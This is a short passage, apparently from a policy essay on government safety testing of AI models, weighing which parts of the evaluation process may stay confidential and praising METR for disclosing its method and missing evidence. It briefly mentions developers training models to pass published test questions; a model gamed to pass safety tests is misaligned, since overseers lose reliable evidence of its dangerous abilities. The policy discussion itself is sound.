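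The government has good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass. Publishing the results for a model with dangerous abilities might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to a general description of the procedure that covers which risks the government tests for, who reads the results, and what happens if a model does badly. METR at least told the public how it had worked, what it concluded, and that most of its best evidence was missing.
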